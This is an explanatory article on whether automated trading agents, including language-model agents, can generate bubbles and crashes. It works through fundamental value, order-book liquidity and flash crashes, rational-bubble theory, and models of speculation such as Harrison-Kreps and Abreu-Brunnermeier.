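# Do interacting automated trading agents generate bubbles and crashes?

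## What are bubbles, crashes and automated trading agents?

A bubble is a sustained rise in an asset's price well above its fundamental value, which is what its expected future payments are worth today. A crash is a deep fall in price. Both are older than computers, and histories of speculative manias existed by the 1840s. Computer programs now send many of the orders that reach stock, futures and currency exchanges, and firms have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to give financial advice and make trading decisions. Whether such programs can produce bubbles and crashes by themselves, as they react to the same information and to one another, is a question about both software and markets.

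### Fundamental value

Suppose an asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period forever, while money in the bank earns 5% per period. A dividend due one period from now is worth 3/1.05, or about 2.86, today, because 2.86 in the bank would grow to 3 by then. The next dividend is worth 3/1.05², or about 2.72. Together, all the future dividends are worth 3/0.05 = 60 today, which is the asset's fundamental value. A bank deposit of 60 also earns 3 per period, so at a price of 60 an investor who ignores risk has no reason to prefer one to the other. Hommes and colleagues built a laboratory market around this asset for human participants in 2008, and Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran the same market with language models in *Machine Spirits*.

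If the price is 120, the dividend is still 3, which is only 2.5% of the price, so the buyer earns less than the bank would pay unless the price rises to 123 by the next period. The buyer is betting on what somebody else will pay. Gürkaynak (2005), in *Econometric Tests of Asset Price Bubbles*, writes the price of a stock as the sum of the discounted value of its expected dividends and a bubble part. Here each part is 60.

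Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters have no agreed definition of how far above 60 the price must go, or for how long, to count as a bubble. Their own criterion is a price above 300, five times fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. This is strict enough to exclude a market that stayed at 150 throughout, though most people would call that market badly overpriced.

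### Why bubbles are hard to identify outside a laboratory

An experimenter knows that the asset is worth 60 because they chose the dividend and the interest rate, but nobody knows a real company's value this way. A stock that is about to pay a dividend of 3 might trade at 100. If dividends will stay at 3 and investors require a return of 5%, the stock is worth 60 and its price is two-thirds above its value. But if dividends will grow by 2% per period, the stock is worth 3/(0.05 − 0.02) = 100, and there is no bubble. It is also worth 100 if dividends stay at 3 and investors require a return of only 3%. The three cases differ only in expected dividend growth and the return investors require, and no one can observe either directly.

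Any test for a bubble is therefore also a test of the model of value it assumes. Gürkaynak surveyed the statistical tests and found that for almost every paper reporting a bubble, another paper relaxed some assumption about fundamentals and fitted the data equally well without a bubble. In 1981, for example, Robert Shiller showed that American stock prices had moved far more than later dividends seemed to justify. John Cochrane answered in 1992 that plausible, time-varying discount rates could account for the movement of prices relative to dividends. Gürkaynak's survey is two decades old and leaves out bubbles that rest on irrational pricing, but the difficulty remains. Wang and Chen (2026) face it in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* when they ask whether AI companies are overpriced, because an expensive stock may be mispriced, or the analyst may have left out growth that investors are right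 to expect.

The economist Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline, and he doubts that anyone can identify one in advance. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested this on the 40 occasions since 1928 when the stocks of an American industry had more than doubled within two years, both outright and relative to the market. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% within a two-year period, and 21 of the 40 run-ups ended in one. Average returns after a run-up were unremarkable, so Fama was right that a steep rise does not by itself predict poor returns. But the chance of a crash grew with the size of the rise, from 20% after an industry had beaten the market by 50%, to 53% after 100% and 80% after 150%. Even in the cases that crashed, prices climbed for another six months on average before they peaked. Forty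 episodes is a small sample, and several belong to the same boom, but it is enough to show that calling a price rise a bubble depends heavily on hindsight.

A flash crash is a deep fall in price within minutes or less, followed by a quick recovery. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses the wider term "flash events" for very large moves, in either direction, that reverse within a few minutes. These are easier to recognise than bubbles because the quick reversal is evidence that the price had moved away from the asset's value. If a price goes from 60 to 48 and back to 60 within minutes, it is hard to believe that the asset's future dividends lost a fifth of their value and regained it.

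### How one sale can move a price

A price can fall that fast, with no change in the asset, because of how exchanges match orders. More than half of the world's financial markets use a limit order book, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The book lists the buy and sell orders that have not yet traded. A limit order sets a price and stays in the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately against the best offers in the book. The bid is the highest price among the waiting buy orders, the ask is the lowest price among the waiting sell orders, and traders usually treat the midpoint between them as the current price.

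In this example, the asset worth 60 has a bid of 59.90 and an ask of 60.10. The table shows the waiting buy orders in two versions of the order book, one full and one thin.

| Price offered | Shares wanted, full book | Shares wanted, thin book |
|---|---|---|
| 59.90 | 100 | 100 |
| 59.80 | 200 | 0 |
| 59.70 | 300 | 0 |
| 59.00 | 400 | 100 |
| 55.00 | 500 | 100 |
| 48.00 | 500 | 300 |

A trader sends a market order to sell 500 shares. In the full book, the order sells 100 shares at 59.90, 200 at 59.80 and 200 at 59.70. The seller receives an average of 59.78 per share, and the bid ends at 59.70, a drop of 0.3%. In the thin book, the same order fills all the bids at 59.90, 59.00 and 55.00 and sells its last 200 shares at 48.00. The seller receives an average of 53.98, and the bid falls by 20%. The asset still pays 3 per period. The price returns as soon as new buyers post orders near 60, so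 the market has had a small flash crash.

The two books differ in liquidity, the ease with which traders can buy or sell in quantity without moving the price. Gould and colleagues, following the economist Albert Kyle, describe a liquid market as one where traders can get in and out quickly at low cost, it takes a large order to move the price by a given amount, and the price recovers quickly after a shock that carries no information. In the thin book, even a small order can move the price a lot, but the price may still recover quickly.

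Much of the liquidity in a modern market comes from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker that buys at 59.90 and sells at 60.10 keeps the difference. In exchange, it risks ending up with stock it does not want and trading with people who know more than it does. When either risk grows, the market maker can lower its buying price or cancel its orders, which thins the order book. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues point out in *The Flash Crash* that exchanges increasingly depend on firms with no formal duty to keep quoting.

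Large price falls do not require large sales. *Stock price jumps* (2008) compared big price moves with trading volume and found that large transactions did not cause most of them. It conjectures that ordinary fluctuations in the flow of orders cause these jumps when the order book is nearly empty.

### Four kinds of trader

Human traders are the benchmark for automated ones. Economists have decades of records of how people trade, and they also run laboratory markets in which volunteers earn money for good trades or accurate forecasts.

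Programs with fixed rules follow instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, such as "buy when the price has risen three days running" or "sell this holding by four o'clock". Many market makers are programs of this kind. High-frequency traders, which are firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold positions briefly, also mostly use fixed rules. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) notes that the term has no universal or legal definition, and researchers tend to identify these firms by how they trade. Kirilenko and colleagues, for example, looked for accounts that traded a great deal but kept returning to small holdings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) associates automated trading in general with better liquidity in normal conditions, but cites studies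 in which some types of program made periods of stress worse.

A reinforcement-learning trader begins without a trading rule. Its designers decide what it can observe, which orders it can place and what counts as success, usually profit. The program then tries trades, often many thousands in a simulated market, and shifts towards the ones that earned most. Its strategy comes out of this training, so the designers may not know what it is until they watch the program trade.

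A language-model agent is a large language model that receives market information and instructions and decides on forecasts or orders. Saxena and colleagues gave each model the rules of the market, the past prices, its own recent predictions and its earnings. Each model wrote a justification and then a forecast, and a formula turned the forecasts of six models into a price. In other experiments, the agents trade. Those in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) received the state of the market and its history at the start of each of 20 trading rounds. A language-model agent has no hand-written trading strategy and may never have practised in the market where it trades. It relies on its training on text and its instructions, so findings about humans or older programs may not carry over.

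### Starting, amplifying and failing to stop

A "spontaneous", or endogenous, bubble or crash arises from the traders' own interaction, without outside news or any other outside shock. For the asset worth 60, the question is whether automated traders who see the same information and try to anticipate one another can push the price far from 60, or make it collapse, while the dividend stays at 3, the interest rate stays at 5% and there is no outside shock. Outside shocks include sales that carry no information about dividends, such as a pension fund selling a huge holding to pay its members.

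People who blame programs for instability may mean that the programs started a fall in price, amplified it, or failed to stop it, and each claim needs its own evidence. In the earlier example of the thin order book, a trader starts the fall by selling 500 shares, which drops the bid to 48. Trend-following programs amplify the fall by selling in response, which drives the price lower. Market makers who cancelled their buy orders that morning fail to stop it because they stay out of the market.

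To show that agents started an instability, a researcher has to rule out every outside cause. A laboratory experiment can do this by fixing the dividend and the interest rate and letting in no news, but its set-up can still influence the result. For instance, participants in the market that Saxena and colleagues copied were told at the outset that the price would probably lie between 0 and 100, and a different hint might have produced a different price path. The most convincing experiment puts different kinds of trader under identical rules. If one population produces a bubble and another keeps the price near 60, the difference must come from the traders.

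In real markets, the usual method is to check whether a price move coincided with news. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2021) matched five years of minute-by-minute prices for 300 American stocks with a news feed. After moves that affected many stocks at once were removed, 106,680 bursts of abnormal price movement remained, and only 1,073 of them, about 1%, began close to a news item. Volatility (the size of price swings) rose abruptly after news and then decayed, whereas in bursts without news it built up gradually beforehand and faded more slowly, as it would if trades were provoking further trades.

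It is easy to conclude too much from that 1%. Most major company news comes out when the market is closed, and a news feed sorted by company misses a good deal. *Riding Wavelets* (Aubrun, Morel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 24 September 2019, when 248 stocks jumped in the same minute as Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump. In the paper's own data, 4.3% of jumps fell within three minutes of a recorded news item, yet about half of all jumps had the volatility pattern that normally marks an outside surprise, quiet before and busy after. Jumps caused by news can also lack this pattern, since traders who expect an announcement may become active before it. Aubrun and colleagues still argue that many simultaneous jumps spread from stock to stock by contagion, but their figures mean that failing to find news is weak evidence that a jump had no outside cause.

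In *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021) had readers go through next-day newspaper reports on 1,179 days since 1900 when the American market moved by at least 2.5%. Journalists offered no reason for 17% of these moves, and the unexplained share fell from about 35% to 10% over the past 90 years, a period in which trading became automated. Journalists offer explanations readily, though. In a small sample of ordinary days, more than half of the reports gave one. These daily data give little support to the idea that trading programs have made large market moves harder to explain, but they can't show what happens within a minute.

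Agents amplify an outside shock, which may itself be well known, when their response moves the price further than the shock alone would have. They do this through positive feedback, in which a fall causes selling that lowers the price further, or a rise causes buying that lifts it further. Researchers can measure the effect in a simulation by applying the same shock with and without the agents, but investigators of a real event have to work from records of who traded when. In its report on a sudden fall in the pound, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, pointed to a combination of factors. It gave significant weight to the time of day and to "mechanistic amplifiers", including hedging flows related to options. In an early version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders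 had not triggered the American crash of 6 May 2010 but had made its swings worse.

Failing to stop a fall is the weakest of the three charges and the easiest to make unfairly, because every trader who did not buy on the way down failed to stop it in some sense. The charge is meaningful only if the agents could have steadied the price. Showing this requires evidence that they had enough money to absorb the selling, had some reason to think the price was wrong, and held back or withdrew. The size of their holdings is a good place to start. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the 2010 crash, the high-frequency traders and market makers together never held a net position of more than 6,000 futures contracts, while a single program was set to sell 75,000.

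## Can a price bubble exist if every trader is rational?

A bubble can exist when every trader is rational, but only under narrow conditions. In a rational bubble, traders with correct expectations pay more than fundamental value because the expected rise in the price makes up for the low dividend and the risk. The price can rise without any outside news. Any bubble that perfectly reasoning trading agents produced by themselves would have to be of this kind.

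### The pricing equation

Take the asset that pays 3 per period while the bank pays 5%. Someone who buys it at p(t) will have the next price plus the dividend one period later. The same money in the bank would grow to 1.05 × p(t). Traders who care only about average returns bid the price to the point where the two are equal:

p(t) = (expected p(t+1) + 3) / 1.05

A constant price of 60 satisfies this, since 63/1.05 = 60. To find the other solutions, write the price as 60 plus a bubble part, b(t). The equation becomes 60 + b(t) = (60 + b(t+1) + 3)/1.05, which reduces to b(t+1) = 1.05 × b(t). The bubble part has to grow at exactly the rate of interest. If it starts at c, the price is

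p(t) = 60 + c(1.05)^t

The table shows a bubble that starts at 1 and one that starts at 60, which gives the price of 120 from the earlier example.

| Period | Price if c = 0 | Price if c = 1 | Price if c = 60 | Rise by next period if c = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 61.00 | 120.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 60 | 61.05 | 123.00 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 60 | 61.10 | 126.15 | 3.31 |
| 10 | 60 | 61.63 | 157.73 | 4.89 |
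| 20 | 60 | 62.65 | 219.20 | 7.96 |
| 50 | 60 | 71.47 | 748.04 | 34.40 |

Each price path is self-fulfilling. If everyone expects a price of 123 next period, the asset is worth (123 + 3)/1.05 = 120 to them now, so they pay 120. If everyone expects 60, the same calculation gives a price of 60 now. On the path that starts at 120, the dividend and the price rise always add up to 5% of the price, but by period 50 the dividend is only 0.4% of the price and the buyer depends on the price rise for the rest of the return. The equation alone doesn't determine which path the price follows. Diba and Grossman (1988), in *The Theory of Rational Bubbles in Stock Prices*, attribute such a bubble to a self-confirming belief that the price depends on something besides the asset's fundamentals.

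### Bubbles that burst

In 1982 Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson proposed a rational bubble that ends, as real bubbles do. If the bubble part of the price survives each period with probability 0.95 and otherwise drops to zero, traders still need it to grow by 5% on average. It must therefore grow faster while it lasts, by 1.05/0.95 − 1, or about 10.5% a period. A price of 120, of which 60 is the bubble, either rises to 126.32 or falls to 60, and the probability-weighted average is 123.

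The expected life of this bubble is 1/0.05 = 20 periods. It has a 36% chance of surviving that long, and if it does, the price reaches 504 and the eventual crash cuts the price by at least 88%. Every trader knows the crash will come but not when, and it can happen without any news about dividends. Blanchard and Watson also considered survival probabilities that change over time. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's survey *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, they suggested that the probability might depend on the bubble's age, its size, or news about the economy. In the last case, news could set off a crash even if it played no part in the boom.

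### A known end date

Suppose the issuer will buy back every share for 60 in period 50, just after paying that period's dividend. A buyer in period 49 will receive 63 one period later, including the dividend, and so pays no more than 63/1.05 = 60. Buyers in period 48 know this, so they also pay no more than 60. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, even if the buy-back is a thousand periods away. A limit on the price has the same effect. In the laboratory market, forecasts could not exceed 1000, and Saxena and colleagues note that rational traders who discovered this limit would return to 60 at once.

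Besides rational traders, this kind of backward induction requires the buyer in period 1 to be confident that the buyers in all later periods will reason the same way, and that each of them is confident of it too.

### The no-bubble condition

Most shares have no end date, so economists use a different argument for them. They discount the price T periods ahead to its value today, p(T)/(1.05)^T, and let T grow. If the price stays at 60, the discounted price is about 5 for T = 50 and shrinks towards zero. On the path that starts at 120, it is about 65 for T = 50 and settles at 60, the size of the initial bubble. The no-bubble condition, or transversality condition, requires the discounted price to shrink to zero. If it holds, c = 0 and the only possible price is 60.

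William Brock and Jean Tirole derived this condition from the incentives of traders who plan over an infinite future. Holding the asset forever brings in dividends worth 60. A trader who sells it for 120 and never buys it back is better off by 60, so every trader wants to sell, but they cannot all do so.

*On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (Tirole, 1982) gives an example in which two traders sell an asset back and forth. The asset pays 1 per period and the interest rate is 100%, so the asset is worth 1, but its price follows the bubble path 2, 3, 5, 9. Every purchase is fair if the buyer looks one period ahead. A buyer who pays 2 collects a dividend of 1 and sells for 3, and the total of 4 next period is worth 2 today. But the original owner can secure a gain of 2 by selling at once and leaving for good, and the other trader can avoid a loss by leaving after a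 sale. They cannot both do this, because the dividends are worth only 1 in total. One trader must end up holding an overpriced asset that nobody will buy, and a trader who thinks that far ahead does not join in.

Tirole calls traders "myopic" if they compare only this period's price with the next. He proves that no bubble can exist when a finite number of traders plan over the whole future instead, even if they have different information and cannot sell short (sell borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price). By this standard, a trading program that judges each purchase only by the next price is myopic, even if its forecasts are accurate.

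Danny Quah objected that the argument is weaker against a bubble that is certain to burst eventually. Diba and Grossman take him to mean that selling the asset permanently is better than holding it only if the bubble lasts forever, and that traders may ignore this possibility because it has zero probability.

### Betting against someone who knows more

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, show why rational traders do not speculate against one another just because they have different information. In their example, two traders consider a one-dollar bet that trader 1 wins if some event happens and trader 2 wins if it does not. Both know the probabilities in the table, but neither always sees the exact signal.

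| Signal | Chance of this signal and the event | Chance of this signal and no event | What trader 1 learns | What trader 2 learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. Trader 1 learns that it is 3 or 4, which makes the event two-thirds likely. Trader 2 learns that it is 2 or 3, which makes the event one-third likely. Both expect to win, so they bet. They would still bet if each first asked whether the other would accept. Trader 1, for instance, would learn nothing from trader 2's acceptance, because trader 2 is willing to bet whether the signal is 3 or 4.

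The traders won't bet if they follow the reasoning through. At signal 1 the event is 80% likely, so trader 2 refuses. If trader 1 learns that the signal is 1 or 2 and trader 2 accepts, the signal must therefore be 2, where trader 1 would probably lose, so trader 1 refuses as well. Trader 1 also refuses at signal 5, so by the same logic trader 2 refuses after learning that the signal is 4 or 5. Trader 2 therefore accepts only after learning that it is 2 or 3. If trader 1 has learned that it is 3 or 4, trader 1 can now work out that the signal is 3 and the odds are even, and will refuse the bet if they dislike risk at all.

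Milgrom and Stokey prove the general result for traders who dislike risk, agree on how to interpret information, and have already made every mutually beneficial trade. New private information then causes no trade, provided it is common knowledge that a proposed trade suits all parties (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on). A person who pays 120 hoping to resell to somebody less well informed is making this kind of trade, and the seller's willingness to sell should be a warning.

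The theorem has limits as an argument against bubbles. It concerns trades, and Milgrom and Stokey show that prices can move to reflect new information without anyone trading. It also leaves out people who trade to insure themselves or, like the pension fund in the earlier example, to raise cash, and real markets contain many such people.

### Economies that never run out of buyers

Tirole's proof depends on a finite number of traders. In a footnote, he replaces the two traders with an infinite sequence of them, each of whom buys the asset once and sells it to the next. The first owner gets 2 for an asset worth 1, and everyone else breaks even because there is always another buyer.

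A growing population can provide a continuing supply of new buyers. In the model in Tirole (1985), *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations*, people work and save when young, then sell their assets to the next generation to pay for old age. A bubble grows at the rate of interest, so it can last only if the savings of the young keep up with it. Suppose the bubble is worth 60, the young save 1,000 in total, and the interest rate is 5%. If savings grow by 2% per period, the bubble exceeds total savings by period 98. Rational buyers foresee this, so the bubble never forms. If savings grow by 7%, the bubble shrinks as a share of savings and can last forever.

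In Tirole's full model, the bubble also raises the interest rate, because people who buy it invest less in productive capital. Lower investment can be an improvement, because an economy that would otherwise grow faster than its interest rate has accumulated too much capital. In that case, the only efficient outcome is one in which the bubble remains large relative to the economy.

Santos and Woodford (1997), in *Rational Asset Pricing Bubbles*, looked for exceptions more generally, in economies with borrowing limits, uninsurable risks, and people who take part in only some markets. They mainly found that bubbles could not exist, and they call the conditions that permit them "relatively fragile". Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2016) summarise a central obstacle in *No-Bubble Condition*, which is that a bubble cannot exist if the present value of the economy's whole future output is finite.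 In that case, output in the distant future is worth almost nothing today. A bubble's present value never shrinks, so the bubble would eventually be worth more than everything the economy produces.

These results show when a bubble is possible. When Tirole's economy has a positive interest rate below its growth rate, for example, the initial bubble can have any size from zero up to a maximum, and the theory does not predict which. Hirano and Toda (2023), in *Bubble Necessity Theorem*, show that a bubble is unavoidable when dividends grow more slowly than the economy but faster than the interest rate that would prevail without the asset. If dividends grow by 2% and that interest rate is 1%, each dividend is worth more today than the one before it, so their total value is infinite. No price can equal that, so an equilibrium without a bubble cannot exist. The dividend of 3 in the running example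 never grows, so it could meet this condition only if the interest rate without the asset were negative.

Tirole had made a similar claim in 1985. *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'* (Pham and Toda, 2025; accepted by *Econometrica* in January 2026) shows that it is wrong as he stated it, by constructing an economy that meets all his assumptions and whose only equilibrium has no bubble. In his model, at least, knowing whether the growth rate or the interest rate is higher is not enough to determine whether there is a bubble.

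All of this concerns saving over generations. It may help explain the prices of assets such as diamonds, paintings and some land, which Tirole suspected sell permanently above their fundamental value. It offers little support for the idea that trading programs could inflate a bubble in an afternoon, because the economy barely grows in that time.

### Why a rational bubble cannot begin late

Diba and Grossman argue that if every trader is rational, a spontaneous bubble can start only on the first day of trading.

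If every trader is rational, the bubble part of the price can never be below zero. Suppose c = −1, so that the price starts at 59. The shortfall grows by 5% per period, and by period 84 it is larger than 60, which would make the price negative. But a share can't have a negative price, because its owner can throw it away. Rational traders therefore never expect such a path.

With surprises added, the equation becomes b(t+1) = 1.05 × b(t) + z(t+1), where z is whatever traders did not foresee. If their expectations are correct, z is zero on average. If there is no bubble today, b(t) = 0 and tomorrow's bubble equals z, which therefore cannot be negative. Since z also averages zero, it must be zero with certainty, so there is no bubble tomorrow either. The same reasoning applies to every later date.

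Once traders think a bubble may appear, part of it is already in the price. For example, if the price is 60 and traders believe there is a 10% chance that a bubble of 6 will appear next period, they expect an average price of 60.60. The asset is then worth (60.60 + 3)/1.05 = 60.57 to them now, so the price cannot be 60.

Any stock with a rational bubble has therefore been overpriced since its first day of trading, and the issuer and first buyers expected this. Diba and Grossman leave open whether such an issuer would want to sell only a limited number of shares. A bubble that bursts also cannot restart, which rules out the repeated booms and crashes that had made Blanchard and Watson's model look realistic. The argument also holds for overlapping generations, because it does not depend on how long traders live or how many there are.

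Rational bubbles are therefore only partly spontaneous. They can grow and burst without news, so rational traders could in principle produce a crash by themselves. But these traders can only continue a bubble that was in the price from the beginning, not start one in a market that has been trading at fundamental value. If a laboratory price stays exactly at its fundamental value of 60 for twenty periods and then climbs to 300 with the dividend and interest rate unchanged, some traders did not have correct expectations.

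In 1991 George Evans partly avoided this problem with a model in which a bubble collapses to a small positive amount instead of zero, so it can grow again. A bubble that falls from 60 to 1 and then grows 5% per period takes 84 periods to recover. Diba and Grossman's logic still holds, because the bubble has existed since the first day. In practice, though, nobody could detect a bubble of 0.01 in a price of 60.01. At the same growth rate, that bubble would take almost 180 periods to reach 60, and it would look like a new bubble to an observer.

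### Tests on house prices

A rational bubble makes prices grow explosively while dividends do not, and Diba and Grossman had developed statistical tests for this difference. Evans was mainly concerned that these tests could miss a bubble that keeps collapsing, because it can look like an ordinary fluctuation in a short run of data. Newer tests by Peter Phillips and colleagues search many shorter periods within the data. When Giglio and colleagues applied one to house prices, it detected bubbles in Britain in 1971–1973 and 2002–2004, and in Singapore in 1980–1981, 1992–1996 and 2007. The test could instead have been picking up rapid changes in the return that buyers required, the problem Gürkaynak found throughout this literature.

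Giglio and colleagues tested for a rational bubble without a model of value by comparing the prices of two ways of owning a house. A freehold lasts forever, while a leasehold returns the house to the freeholder after a fixed term, often 999 years. Backward induction rules out a rational bubble in a leasehold because the lease has an end date, but a freehold can have one. The price difference between the two is what people pay today to own the house after the lease expires. Without a bubble, this difference should be almost zero for very long leases. Even if the discount rate is only one percentage point above the growth of rents, ownership from year 700 onwards accounts for 0.09% of a freehold's price.

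The data for England and Wales covered 7.6 million house sales between 1995 and 2013, including about 353,000 sales of leases with more than 700 years to run. The Singapore data covered about 379,000 sales, including 25,000 of such leases. The researchers compared properties of the same type, sold in the same year and the same small area, and adjusted for features such as size and age. They also checked that annual rents were the same, since a difference in quality could have hidden a bubble.

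In England and Wales, long leases and freeholds sold for prices within 0.1% of each other, and the estimate was precise enough to exclude a bubble of more than 1.1% of the freehold price with 95% confidence. Real house prices in the UK had risen by 86% between 2000 and 2007, and a bubble worth 0.1% of the price would have had to grow by 86,000% to account for that rise. Long leases were, if anything, slightly more expensive than freeholds in 2002–2004, when the statistical test had detected a bubble. When 217 combinations of area and year were tested separately, seven showed a significant discount on long leases, compared with about five expected by chance.

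Domeij and Ellingsen (2020), in *Rational Bubbles in UK Housing Markets*, dispute the conclusion. British leaseholders have a legal right to buy the freehold, and Domeij and Ellingsen find that exercising it is cheap. If so, a long lease includes a cheap option on any bubble in the freehold, and the lease and the freehold would sell for the same price whether or not there was a bubble. Domeij and Ellingsen also reject the possible reply that rational owners would give up the freehold cheaply only if they had concluded that it contained no bubble.

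Leaseholders in Singapore have no right to buy the freehold, so the objection does not apply there. But the Singapore estimate is much less precise: long leases sold for 1.3% less than freeholds, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so a bubble of up to about 8% of the price would be consistent with the data. A large rational bubble in Singapore is still unlikely, while the British result depends on how one values the right to buy the freehold.

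The comparison does not test for bubbles in shares, or for bubbles that can affect an asset with an end date. In Britain, the price of 999-year leases rose along with that of freeholds. If the boom was a bubble that leases could have in their own right, it would have to be explained by theories, most of which drop the assumption that all traders are rational and share the same beliefs and information.

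## Why do traders buy an asset they know is overpriced?

Traders buy an asset they know is overpriced when they expect to sell it before the price falls. Backward induction rules this out if all traders are rational and can count on each other to be. But real traders may disagree about the asset's value, be unsure when others will sell, or trade with people who chase rising prices, and any of these can make the purchase sensible.

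### Guessing what others will pay

In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average taste of all the competitors. A reader who wants to win picks the faces they expect others to pick, not their own favorites, and the others do the same. Likewise, a trader who thinks a share is worth 60 may pay 120 for it if they expect to sell it for 130 next month.

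Michael Harrison and David Kreps turned this idea into a model in 1978. Their investors disagree about how to interpret news, and none of them can sell short. Suppose two groups both value an asset at 60 today, and a company report tomorrow is equally likely to be good or bad. Group A will value the asset at 80 after a good report and 40 after a bad one. Group B thinks the report is meaningless and will stay at 60. Tomorrow's price will be 80 if the report is good, because A will buy, and 60 if it is bad, because B will. The average is 70, so both groups will pay 70 today, although neither thinks the asset is worth more than 60 to someone who has to keep it. The extra 10 is the value of being able to resell to whichever group is more optimistic tomorrow.

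This overpricing exists before any news arrives, but it depends on the ban on short selling. After a good report, B thinks 80 is too much and can only stay out of the market. If B could sell short, the price would end up below 80 and the chance to resell would be worth less today. The overpricing also requires each group to be rich enough to buy all the shares. Each group knows what the other believes and thinks the other is wrong. Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem therefore does not apply, because it assumes traders agree on how to interpret information.

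### Not knowing when others will sell

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) shows that a bubble can last even when professional traders agree that the asset is overpriced, can sell it short, and together have enough money to bring the price down.

In their model, the price rises above fundamental value at an unknown moment. It keeps growing faster than the interest rate because enthusiastic investors believe in a "new economy". The professionals notice the overpricing one after another. Each knows how long the whole group takes to notice, but not whether they noticed early or late. The enthusiasts buy whatever the professionals sell, up to a limit, so the price falls once enough professionals have sold. If too few sell, the bubble still bursts when it reaches some maximum size.

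A professional who has noticed the bubble must decide when to sell. Suppose the price is 120, the asset is worth 60, the price grows by 10% per period and the bank pays 5%. If the bubble survives the next period, a trader who has sold earns 6 in the bank but misses a gain of 12, so selling costs 6. If the bubble bursts, selling avoids a loss of 60. So the trader should sell once the chance of a crash exceeds about 6/60, or 10% per period.

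The exact rule applies to a very short interval, over which the bubble almost certainly survives. Let g be the growth rate of the price, r the interest rate, β the share of the price that a crash would destroy, and h the chance of a crash per period. Selling costs g − r per unit of price and saves h × β on average, so the trader sells when

h > (g − r) / β

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.05/0.50 = 10%. If the bubble were only a fifth of the price, the threshold would be 0.05/0.20 = 25%, so traders tolerate a higher risk of a crash while a bubble is small.

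The chance of a crash depends on how far apart the professionals' discoveries are. Suppose it takes 10 periods for enough of them to notice, and they all then wait the same length of time before selling. If the bubble still exists when a trader is about to sell, the trader can infer that it will burst within the next 10 periods. If traders have no idea when the overpricing began, every moment in that span is equally likely, and the chance of a crash is 1/10 per period. This chance equals the threshold when the bubble is half the price. If fundamental value grows at 5%, the bubble reaches this size after about 14 periods, so each trader holds the asset for almost four periods after learning that it is overpriced. In the general formula, traders have some prior idea of when overpricing begins, which raises the crash risk and makes the bubble smaller.

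Backward induction can still shorten the bubble. If traders expect a crash at a certain time, they sell a little earlier, which brings the crash forward. But an earlier crash is also smaller, which gives them more reason to stay in the market, so the process stops before the bubble disappears. If the professionals discover the overpricing at times that are far enough apart, they never burst the bubble.

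The bubble never becomes common knowledge in this example. After 10 periods, enough professionals know about the bubble to burst it. It bursts in period 14, before they would learn in period 20 that enough of them know. The professionals also profit at the expense of the enthusiasts, so Tirole's argument that one rational trader's gain must be another's loss does not apply.

The model's weakest point is its assumption that nobody sees the professionals selling until the price collapses. Abreu and Brunnermeier acknowledge that if the price fell steadily as the professionals sold, it would reveal when the bubble began. They expect their main results to hold if prices were noisier, but do not prove it. They also take the enthusiasts' buying as given, so the professionals in the model fail to stop a bubble that other people started.

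### Buying ahead of trend followers

Well-informed speculators can also push the price up. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) models a market with trend followers, who buy after the price has risen. Speculators who expect this buy first, and the rise they cause attracts the trend followers.

Suppose good news raises the value of an asset from 60 to 66. The speculators hear it at date 1 and ordinary investors at date 2, the last chance to trade before the asset pays out. At date 2 the trend followers buy half a share for every unit by which the price rose between dates 0 and 1. Everyone else together sells one share for every unit by which the price exceeds 66. These orders balance at a price of 72, where the trend followers want six shares and the others sell six. The speculators can work this out at date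 1, so they bid the price up to 72 then. They profit by selling the asset short for 72 at date 2, when it is worth 66 on average.

Without the speculators, the price would stay at 60 until date 2 and then rise to 66, and the trend followers would have no earlier rise to chase. The speculators therefore double the effect of genuine news on the price.

This result depends on timing. In *Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders*, Arnold and Brunner add one more trading date before the asset pays out. With the same numbers, the price now goes to 66 and stays there if speculators are present. Without them, it reaches 66 at date 2 and 69 at date 3, because the trend followers chase the late rise. Speculators therefore stabilise the price in this version. More generally, Arnold and Brunner find no overshooting when the time between the news and the payout is longer than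 the trend followers' memory of price changes, so they doubt that the mechanism explains bubbles that grow for years on news about the distant future.

### Mistaking other people's reactions for news

Bastianello and Fontanier (2023), in *Partial Equilibrium Thinking, Extrapolation, and Bubbles*, explain why people might chase prices. An investor who sees a price rise may reasonably suspect that somebody has good news, and buy. Many others make the same inference, and their buying raises the price again. A fully rational investor would recognise that the second rise is a reaction to the first. The uninformed traders in their model overlook that others are learning from the price too, so they take the second rise as a sign of more good news and buy again.

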